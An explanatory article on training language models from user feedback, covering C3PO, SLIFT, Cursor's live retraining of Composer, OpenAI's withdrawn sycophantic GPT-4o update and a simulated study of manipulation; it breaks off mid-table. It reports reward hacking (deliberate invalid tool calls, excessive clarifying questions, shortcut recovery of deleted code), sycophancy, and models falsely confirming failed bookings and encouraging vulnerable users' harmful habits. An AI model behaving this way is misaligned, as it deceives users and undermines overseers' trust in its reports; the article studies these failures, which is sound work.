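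A correction stored as a note can still be applied too widely. In the tests of *OP-Bench* (2026), assistants with memory retrieved notes unrelated to the request and gave them too much weight. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user asks for audio to fall asleep to, and the system may retrieve a note that this user likes music with a strong rhythm.

### C3PO: examples of where a rule does not apply

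*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced C3PO, a method that turns a single sentence of feedback into training examples for cases where it applies and cases where it does not. One such rule was to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. GPT-4 listed kinds of request where the rule might matter and, for each kind, wrote prompts that the rule covered and prompts that it did not. Unrelated prompts came from an existing collection.

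| Prompts | Example | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Follow the rule |
| Near scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Answer as before |
| Out of scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Answer as before |

The model in training answers all of these prompts. For those in scope, it also revises its answer to follow the rule. The loss is

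L(C3PO) = L(pair, in scope) + λ₁ · L(imitate, out of scope) + λ₂ · L(imitate, near scope)

The first term is the DPO loss, with the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. The other two terms train the model to imitate its own earlier answers. The near-scope prompts matter most for teaching the model where the correction stops applying, since a model could easily tell a Python question from one about Haiti and still drop its explanations whenever someone mentions Python.

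DPO can push a model further than the revisions it learns from. Write π⁻ for the original model and π⁺ for the same model when it revises. Stephan and colleagues show that the best policy for the first term is proportional to

π⁻(y | x) · [ π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x) ]^(1/β)

With β at 1, the best policy equals π⁺. Suppose the original model puts emojis in 90 per cent of emails to bosses and the revising model in 20 per cent. With β at 0.5, the best policy uses them in 0.7 per cent. The formula covers only prompts in scope, so it does not limit how other emails change.

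Stephan and colleagues tested 100 rules, half of them written by GPT-4, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In the table, adherence measures how much better the new answers follow the rule than the old ones did where the rule applies, with a maximum of 1. Unwanted change measures how much the answers shift, in either direction, where the rule doesn't apply.

| Method | Adherence | Unwanted change |
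|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Rule in the prompt, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Imitate the revisions | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Imitate the revisions and the old answers | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on the revisions | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

C3PO cut unwanted change by about 70 per cent compared with putting the rule in the prompt, but adherence to the rule was somewhat lower. The prompted model overused the rule even when instructed to apply it selectively. DPO without the two imitation terms did worse than C3PO on both measures.

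When Stephan and colleagues held the model more tightly to its old behaviour, by making it match its old probabilities for every possible token on out-of-scope prompts, it followed the rule much less well where the rule did apply. They also trained a separate adapter for each rule in a pair and added the two together, which preserved nearly all of the adherence to both rules. They tried this with ten pairs, far fewer rules than a deployed model would collect.

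GPT-4 both wrote the training prompts and scored most of the answers. All 100 rules were meant for particular contexts, but a user who just types "too long" does not say when the correction should apply.

### SLIFT: would every fully valid answer have this property?

Li and colleagues address such messages in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. Their method, SLIFT, first prompts the model to split a user's message into separate points. In a second prompt, the model receives the original task and one point at a time, and gives each point one of three labels.

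Let V(x) be the set of all answers that fully satisfy the task x, and V(x; c) the part of that set with the property c that the user mentioned. The labels are

- Fix, a requirement, if V(x; c) = V(x), so every fully valid answer has the property;
- Spec, an optional refinement, if V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty;
- Null, nothing to learn from, if the point is vague, conflicts with the task or asks for something else.

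In Li and colleagues' example, one message contains a factual correction, a length limit, a request for a kitchen analogy and a request for an unrelated poem.

| Part of the message | Result of the test | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | An answer with the error is not fully valid | Fix |
| Length limit | The task requires it, so a longer answer is not fully valid | Fix |
| Kitchen analogy | A good answer may include one or do without | Spec |
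| Poem | It is a separate piece of work, not a property of the answer | Null |

The length limit counts as a requirement only because the original task implies it. If the user had first thought of it after reading the answer, the same words would get the label Spec. The prompt includes an instruction not to treat a later demand as evidence that the task required it. "I said YES or NO only" is a Fix because the user set that condition in the question. "No emojis when I write to my boss" would probably be a Spec, because an email to a boss can be valid with an emoji.

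In a sample of real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19 per cent of the points Fix, 43 per cent Spec and 38 per cent Null. A method that trains on whole messages would therefore apply many optional or irrelevant points to every user.

### A default and an optional second step

SLIFT trains two adapters on the same frozen model. The Generalist learns only from the Fix points, by hindsight self-distillation. If F stands for the Fix points in a message and n for the number of tokens in the logged answer, its loss is

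L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ π₀(· | x, F, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ) + λ · KL( π(· | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ π₀(· | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ) ]

Here π is the Generalist and π₀ the frozen model. The first KL term pulls the Generalist towards the answer that π₀ would give if it knew the requirements. The second is an anchor that pulls it back towards what π₀ would write without them. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.5. At each position, the loss is then smallest when the new probabilities are proportional to

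π₀(with F)^(2/3) · π₀(without F)^(1/3)

In the water example from the previous section, the model stops after YES with probability 0.25 without the objection and 0.90 with it. With the anchor, the best value for this probability is about 0.75, and the probability of a comma falls from 0.30 to 0.06 instead of 0.02.

This anchor limits how far the model moves on the logged answers that needed correcting, while C3PO's anchor covers other requests, where the correction doesn't apply. SLIFT controls scope mainly by selecting which points reach the Generalist.

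The Specialist learns from the Spec points. It reads a task and the Generalist's answer, then writes either KEEP or APPLY, with a short instruction after APPLY. To create the Specialist's training examples, the frozen model is also given the Spec points from the user's message. It may choose APPLY only if something in the task or the answer makes a refinement relevant and the answer doesn't yet include it. The user's request alone is not enough, so the kitchen analogy would become a KEEP example unless the task or the answer gave some reason to use one.

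When a new question arrives, the Generalist answers it. If the Specialist writes KEEP, the user gets that answer unchanged. Otherwise, the Generalist revises it once. In one test, a user wanted an email asking a manager for feedback on a dashboard and advice on publishing it. The Generalist's email covered everything, but the Specialist suggested making it easier for a busy manager to scan. The revision had a shorter opening and two bullet points.

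### Results on simulated and real feedback

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-14B, once on simulated feedback from MemoryBench and once on 15,000 examples from WildFB, a dataset of real reactions that Peng and colleagues extracted from WildChat. Each cell gives Qwen's score, then Ministral's. The MemoryBench scores are for new tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other two columns give scores for the models trained on WildFB.

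| Method | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.2 / 49.8 | 82.6 / 65.9 | 44.5 / 63.8 |
| Retrieve similar past conversations (BM25) | 49.0 / 49.6 | – | – |
| Best memory system (A-Mem) | 47.5 / 48.1 | – | – |
| Imitate rewritten answers | 48.6 / 49.3 | 81.8 / 64.7 | 43.4 / 62.5 |
| DPO on rewritten answers | 47.8 / 48.4 | 82.0 / 65.0 | 43.8 / 62.9 |
| Self-distillation on the whole message | 49.6 / 48.7 | 79.8 / 63.5 | 41.8 / 60.8 |
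| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.9 / 51.4 | 84.4 / 67.3 | 47.0 / 64.3 |
| SLIFT | 55.9 / 53.2 | 86.4 / 69.7 | 47.7 / 66.4 |

SLIFT has the best score in every column, and the models' knowledge scores on MMLU-Pro hardly changed. On new WildFB requests, the reward model of Peng and colleagues rated SLIFT's answers higher than the logged ones 78.8 per cent of the time for Qwen and 81.1 per cent for Ministral, only 1.4 and 1.1 points above the untrained models.

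The larger gains on MemoryBench came from unusually helpful feedback. Ai and colleagues explain that its simulated users base their feedback on the right answer or the scoring criteria where the dataset provides them. The test tasks also come from the same datasets as the training tasks. Another model classified the feedback as fully usable in 97 per cent of the MemoryBench tasks and 50 per cent of the WildFB tasks. Two researchers worked on both SLIFT and MemoryBench.

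Comparing the Generalist alone with the other training methods is fairer, because the full system can revise its answer before the user sees it. Li and colleagues did not test how much a revision without the Specialist's advice would have helped. The Specialist rarely intervenes. With Ministral, its advice changed none of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro answers and 71 of the 541 IFEval answers, which raised the IFEval score by 2.4 points.

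Self-distillation on whole messages made both models worse on WildFB, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had reported gains for Qwen3-8B on the same two tests. The new experiment used different conversations and trained an adapter, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result. It also doesn't show why SLIFT did better, because the Generalist had an anchor that the baseline lacked, and Li and colleagues never tested SLIFT without the anchor.

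### Which parts of the method matter

They did remove five other parts, one at a time. The table again gives Qwen's score, then Ministral's.

| Version | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SLIFT | 55.9 / 53.2 | 86.4 / 69.7 | 47.7 / 66.4 |
| One label for the whole message | 53.0 / 51.3 | 83.8 / 67.9 | 45.5 / 65.2 |
| Labels chosen without seeing the task | 51.1 / 50.7 | 83.0 / 67.3 | 44.3 / 64.0 |
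| Generalist learns Fix and Spec points | 52.3 / 51.1 | 82.9 / 67.6 | 44.6 / 64.6 |
| Spec points discarded, no Specialist | 51.9 / 51.4 | 84.4 / 67.3 | 47.0 / 64.3 |
| Specialist trained without KEEP examples | 51.2 / 50.9 | 72.2 / 57.6 | 46.4 / 64.1 |

The last row is the clearest sign of overgeneralisation. Without examples of when to leave an answer alone, the Specialist lowered both models' IFEval scores to at least 8 points below the untrained models' scores, probably because its refinements broke instructions that the answers already followed.

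The evidence that optional refinements harm the default model is weaker. For Qwen trained on WildFB, including these refinements in the Generalist's training lowered its scores by 1.5 points on IFEval and 2.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with discarding them. For Ministral, including them raised both scores slightly.

### Who decides what the task required

Li and colleagues had Qwen3.7-Max, a larger model, check samples of the labels and training examples. The table gives the percentage it agreed with.

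| Step | MemoryBench | WildFB |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the message into points | 92.7 | 84.0 |
| Fix labels | 92.2 | 84.4 |
| Spec labels | 92.6 | 83.2 |
| Null labels | 87.8 | 85.2 |
| Training examples for the Specialist | 89.8 | 84.0 |

Of 500 WildFB points labelled Fix, the larger model classified 44 as optional and 22 as no basis for learning. The Generalist would learn all 66 as defaults. These figures measure agreement between two models, not agreement with people, and both models can make the same mistake.

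In SLIFT, the model being trained labels the corrections, and on MemoryBench it had also written the faulty answers. Suppose it names Sydney as the capital of Australia and a user corrects it to Canberra. Applying the test means judging whether every valid answer gives Canberra, but the labelling prompt supplies no outside facts to settle this. If the model is still more likely to answer Sydney, it may label the correction Null and learn nothing. If a user wrongly insists on Sydney and the model is uncertain, it may label the claim Fix and learn the error as a default.

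Even a model that knew every fact would get requests that leave out requirements. For example, a vegan might ask for a lasagne recipe without mentioning their diet and get one with beef, which is useless to them. Their correction, "make it vegan", is a Spec by SLIFT's test because the request didn't include that requirement. The Specialist is instructed not to assume preferences it can't observe, so the user may have to repeat the correction next time. The same instruction protects other users from unwanted vegan recipes.

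Researchers can also disagree about how widely the same message should apply. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email to a teammate, Kleine Buening and colleagues expected the model to write later work emails more formally. SLIFT would not make formality the default, since an informal email to a teammate can be valid.

Both of SLIFT's adapters serve all users. *UPSHIFT* (2026) instead keeps the model's weights frozen and learns each user's preferences separately. It combines the shifts that a user's interventions cause in the model's internal representations to look for a stable direction that should also please that user in later tasks. The method assumes that people intervene, on average, to get an answer they will like better. The model can then suit two users with opposite tastes, but a factual correction from one does not improve the other's answers.

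## Cursor's coding agent, retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, says it retrains a commercial model on its customers' reactions several times a day. The model, Composer, is an agent that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits the code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor described the process in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning). Nearly all of the evidence comes from the company.

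### From reactions to new weights in five hours

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version of Composer, turns their reactions into rewards, and uses the rewards to update all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours. The new version goes to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them.

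The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor's research team, 2026) also describes tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions it should answer without editing code.

Cursor first tried this approach on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

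0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when p is above 25 per cent. The retrained Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so Tab had mostly learned when not to show one.

### Why speed matters

The update for Tab follows a standard formula for the gradient of the average reward J:

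∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

It holds only for on-policy data, and after an update the logged answers come from an older version.

Suppose Composer can fix a bug with method A, which has an average reward of 0.1, or method B, which has an average reward of 0.5. The old version chose A 90 per cent of the time, and the current one chooses each half the time. If training uses the current version's answers, B contributes five times as much reward as A, so the model shifts towards B. If it uses the old version's answers, A contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B contributes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the same formula shifts the model towards A, the worse method. Subtracting the average reward first would correct the direction in this example, but the size of the update would still depend on how often the old version chose each method.

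A five-hour cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues report that the rewards are still so noisy that each update needs a large batch of sessions. They expect older data to make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. As agents take on longer jobs, users will respond less often, though they will be judging a finished piece of work. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company would eventually have to lengthen the retraining cycle for this reason.

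Learning from real users can't replace simulated training, so Cursor trains Composer mostly in simulated coding sessions. In a simulation, Composer can attempt the same task many times and the trainer can compare the results, whereas a user's request yields a single attempt. Cassano added that the live method leaves processors idle for long periods, and that a model has to be good before enough people will use it.

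### What the A/B test measured

Cursor gave some users the retrained Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, group sizes, margins of error or number of updates between the two versions. If the percentages are relative and users expressed dissatisfaction in 10 per cent of follow-ups before, the share fell to about 9.7 per cent. Detecting such a small difference reliably takes about 145,000 follow-ups in each group. Cursor may well have had that many, since Tab alone handles more than 400 million requests a day.

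The first two measures probably overlap with the rewards. Cursor keeps the exact reward secret, but it is based on users' responses and partly on the agent's edits. If the model was trained to improve a measure, a better score on it is weak evidence of better code. An edit may stay because it is right, because nobody has noticed the mistake, or because fixing it is too much trouble. The share of edits that stay can also rise if the agent attempts only easy edits, and dissatisfied follow-ups can fall if disappointed users stop writing. The published results don't cover bugs, security or how many tasks users finished.

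### A complaint becomes a score

When a user complains in words, the live training appears to use only the fact that the user was dissatisfied. Cassano described looking for signals that the user was "happy or sad" about what the model had produced. Suppose one user writes, "You edited the wrong file, the bug is in the parser," and another writes, "This is useless." If Cursor counts both as dissatisfied follow-ups, both lead to the same kind of update, which makes the agent's recent actions less likely, and the first user's information about the parser is lost. In OpenClaw-RL, described earlier, a judge could have turned that information into a hint.

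Cursor does use the content of written comments, but more slowly. In a conference talk, AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said the company classifies users' ratings and comments to find weaknesses to fix in later versions. This helps it design new tests and training tasks. In a forum post, *Share your Thoughts on Composer 2.5!*, the company also asked for written comments and promised to read them all.

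### Two ways to escape a bad reward

Composer learned to exploit two flaws in the rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the negative reward.

This could happen without the model planning it. On a hard task, most attempts with valid calls fail, so training makes those calls less likely. The training data excludes broken calls, so they gain some of the probability that valid calls lose. On easy tasks, valid calls usually succeed and gain probability instead. Cursor fixed the flaw by including broken calls as negative examples.

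The second flaw was harder to spot, because Cursor does want Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and a question involves no edit, so Composer learned to ask one when an edit was risky. The reward didn't penalize asking too often, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the share, which they say would otherwise have dropped steeply.

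Cursor hasn't published the old or the new formula, but a simple version shows the problem. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question scores 0. An edit with a probability p of being kept scores 2p − 1 on average. Asking then scores higher on average whenever p is below 50 per cent, even if the request was clear. If an unnecessary question scored −0.4 instead, editing would score higher whenever p was above 30 per cent.

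Tab also gets a reward of 0 for doing nothing, but in its case this was intentional. A programmer loses little when Tab shows no suggestion, whereas someone who asks an agent to fix a bug still needs the fix.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step between the user's reaction and the reward may contain a flaw. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to hide. Cheating in a simulation just raises the model's score, whereas real users want their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat effectively alerts the developers to a flaw.

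The two cases only weakly support this argument. The broken tool calls may have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance couldn't affect the reward. In the second case, Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with the discovery, and monitoring works in simulations too. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, Composer recovered the signature of a deleted function from a leftover cache. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Automated monitoring helped Cursor find both shortcuts.

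Jackson and colleagues also say their argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, which reward hacking puts in doubt. Users soon notice an agent that keeps asking questions instead of editing, but they are less likely to notice a security hole. They may also reward flattery, as happened with the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

Cassano said that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. Training on real sessions has the advantage of removing that difference. But a failure in live training disrupts a customer's work, while a failure in simulation only wastes some of Cursor's computing time.

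### Written hints in Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, also learned from text feedback. An agent's session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent makes one bad tool call among hundreds and still finishes the task, the final reward hardly changes, so the model learns little about that mistake.

Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the point where the model could have done better. In its example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, and the hint is a reminder listing the available tools. For that turn only, the trainer then uses the hint-based distillation described earlier to make the wrong tool less likely and a valid one more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole session.

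Cursor used these hints to correct coding style and communication as well as tool calls. It says "we construct a short hint", but not who or what writes it. *COMPOSER RECIPE MAPPING*, an outside attempt to reproduce the method, lists this as an unsolved gap. A simple program could produce the list of tools, but recognizing a confusing explanation requires a person or another model. Robinson called the method teaching the model to "coach itself", which fits the use of the same model as teacher but doesn't establish where the hints come from.

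Neither Cursor's announcement nor Robinson's talk describes using customers' messages as hints. So there is evidence that Cursor trains on customers' reactions and on written feedback, but not that it trains on the wording of customers' complaints.

Cursor hasn't published a comparison of training with and without the hints. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, so its benchmark scores can't show how much the hints contributed.

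### From Cursor to Grok Build

In April 2026, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*), and it has since bought the company. The product is now called Grok Build (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*). It keeps Cursor's agent harness, the software that connects the model to files and tools (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). It is unclear whether the five-hour retraining continues.

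SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, already had a coding tool called Grok Build. In one test, it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The company promised to delete the data it had collected. On 12 July, it also stopped retaining users' data by default, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026).

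### What users agree to

According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train its models on users' prompts, code and editing actions when a setting called Privacy Mode is off, and promises not to train on customers' data when it is on. Both rules were still in the 3 September 2026 version archived by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. Users choose the setting when they create an account, but Martisiute (2026) reports in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* having allowed training by accident.

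These rules imply that the live training used only sessions with Privacy Mode off, although Jackson and colleagues don't say so. If so, companies with strict confidentiality rules probably had less influence on Composer than other customers did.

The terms of other AI companies show what they may do with conversations, but not whether they retrain models on users' reactions as Cursor does. Turning off ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting keeps new chats out of training but doesn't withdraw earlier ones that were already eligible, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026). The contractors OpenAI hired read real conversations, and even without usernames, summaries from ChatGPT's memory can give them more context about the user.

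Axios reports that Anthropic began keeping users' data for 30 days when it released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, saying this was to support its safety work. The policy doesn't show whether Anthropic trains on that data.

Google's terms for its coding tool Antigravity let the company record users' interactions and feedback. Users can ask by email for their data to be deleted. A user quoted these terms on Google's developer forum, in *Antigravity data training opt out*, and asked how to turn off training. The user had found no clear way to do so, even with a paid subscription. These terms don't show how Google treats conversations with its Gemini chatbot.

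## Training on user approval: ChatGPT's withdrawn update and a simulated study

In April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update to ChatGPT three days after completing its release. The model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their own interests. The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The year before, researchers had shown in a simulation that training on ratings could teach a model to manipulate a small group of vulnerable users.

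### How a new reward can weaken an old one

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fuller account of the failure. During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o writes answers to prompts, and several reward signals rate whether the answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape what the model learns.

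OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a weighted average shows how an extra reward can change the outcome. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.4 on expected approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, the flattering answer wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

which is true when w is above about 29 per cent. The existing signals still favour the candid answer, but they no longer decide the result. OpenAI believes something like this happened: the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

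Besides the ratings, the update included new ways of using memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account includes a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

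### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but did not require a sycophancy test before release. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was following the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' concerns.

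The A/B test had the same weakness as Cursor's. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings, which it could do by flattering users.

Later reporting suggests that the warnings were clearer than OpenAI said. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the company's handling of the problem for the *New York Times* in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

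OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback, and to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It promised to let volunteers test some updates early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Long-term satisfaction is harder to train on than a thumbs-up, because it can only be measured later and many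 answers contribute to it.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a reward makes a model agree more with false beliefs. They start from the objective described at the beginning of this article, which is reward minus β times the KL penalty. The policy that maximises it is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z

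where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Consider a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief, and let A(y) be 1 if the answer endorses that belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

Cov( A(y), exp( r(x, y) / β ) ) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the original model's answers. It is positive when the answers that agree tend to have larger values of exp(r/β). If the original model agrees with probability p, the change can also be written as

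p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers that agree and m₀ is the average among those that don't. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose the original model agrees 20 per cent of the time, and agreeing answers always earn 0.5 more reward than other answers. With β at 1, training raises agreement to 29 per cent. Lowering β to 0.25 weakens the penalty, and agreement rises to 65 per cent. If the original model never agrees, p is 0 and training has no effect, so a model that already gives correct answers high probability has some protection.

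When training is light, agreement rises only if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Stronger training gives more influence to the few answers with very high rewards. For example, suppose every correction gets a reward of 0, while one agreeing answer in ten gets 3 and the other nine get −0.5. Agreeing answers then average −0.15. With light training (β = 10), m₁ is 0.99 and m₀ is 1, so agreement falls slightly. With stronger training (β = 1), m₁ is about 2.6 and agreement rises. An operator who checked only the reward model's averages, or who tested the model only early in training, could miss the rise.

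Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. It subtracts a penalty of β · log(m₁/m₀), when this is positive, from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. In the first example the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. They have not tested it. To apply the correction, the trainer must know when the user's belief is false and reliably detect agreement, even when it is only implied.

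### Do people reward agreement?

The formula doesn't show how often rewards are biased, so Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward for about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-reward answer from several made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the rest.

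*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also reports a mixed pattern in three sets of human preferences. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. This is evidence against the claim that training on human preferences always makes a model flatter users.

Users' ratings may be more biased than those of paid annotators. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they are more likely to share any misconception in the prompt. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from such people. The conjecture is untested, but ratings from Claude users are consistent with it. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 rated interactions for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or make value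 judgements or personal decisions for them. Interactions with moderate or severe signs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Users who showed regret, for instance after sending a personal message that Claude had written, gave lower ratings than average. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings, presumably because they had not noticed the error. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, so the data don't prove that users preferred the harmful part. In a separate test with 360 invented prompts, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not clearly encourage or discourage such behaviour.

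Han and colleagues at Meta published the effect of giving approval different weights, which OpenAI did not publish. They trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart from users, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). They tested the resulting chatbots on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
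|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because users often end a chat with a heart, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot learned to close conversations, and in one published example it answered a greeting with a farewell. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The safety score fell at both weights. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so training on it could hardly have improved accuracy. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, but their results confirm that a small weight on approval can noticeably change a deployed model, even alongside other rewards.

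### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when ratings are the only reward. They put Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, into four settings, using about 128,000 opening situations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
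|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants support for a harmful wish, such as to gamble, steal or drink | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | The user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks and encourage it |
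| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round, the current model talked to simulated users. Another language model, usually a second copy of Llama 3 8B, then rated each answer from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on these with KTO. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

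Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked for approval to take medicine from work and sell it. The trained model described the theft as a temporary loan and gave advice on hiding it. In the booking setting, users disliked hearing about an error and couldn't see the failed tool call, so they rated a false confirmation higher than an honest report of the failure. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights also learned harmful behaviour.

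Williams and colleagues had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done during training. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who find justifications for what they already want to do. An operator who read only this reasoning could therefore be falsely reassured.

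### How the model found 2 per cent of users

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues knew this was unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would value an honest warning. They therefore made most users reward good advice and only a minority reward encouragement of their harmful habits. Even when this minority was 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

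An invented set of average ratings shows why this pays:

| What the model does | The 2% it can manipulate | The other 98% | Average rating |
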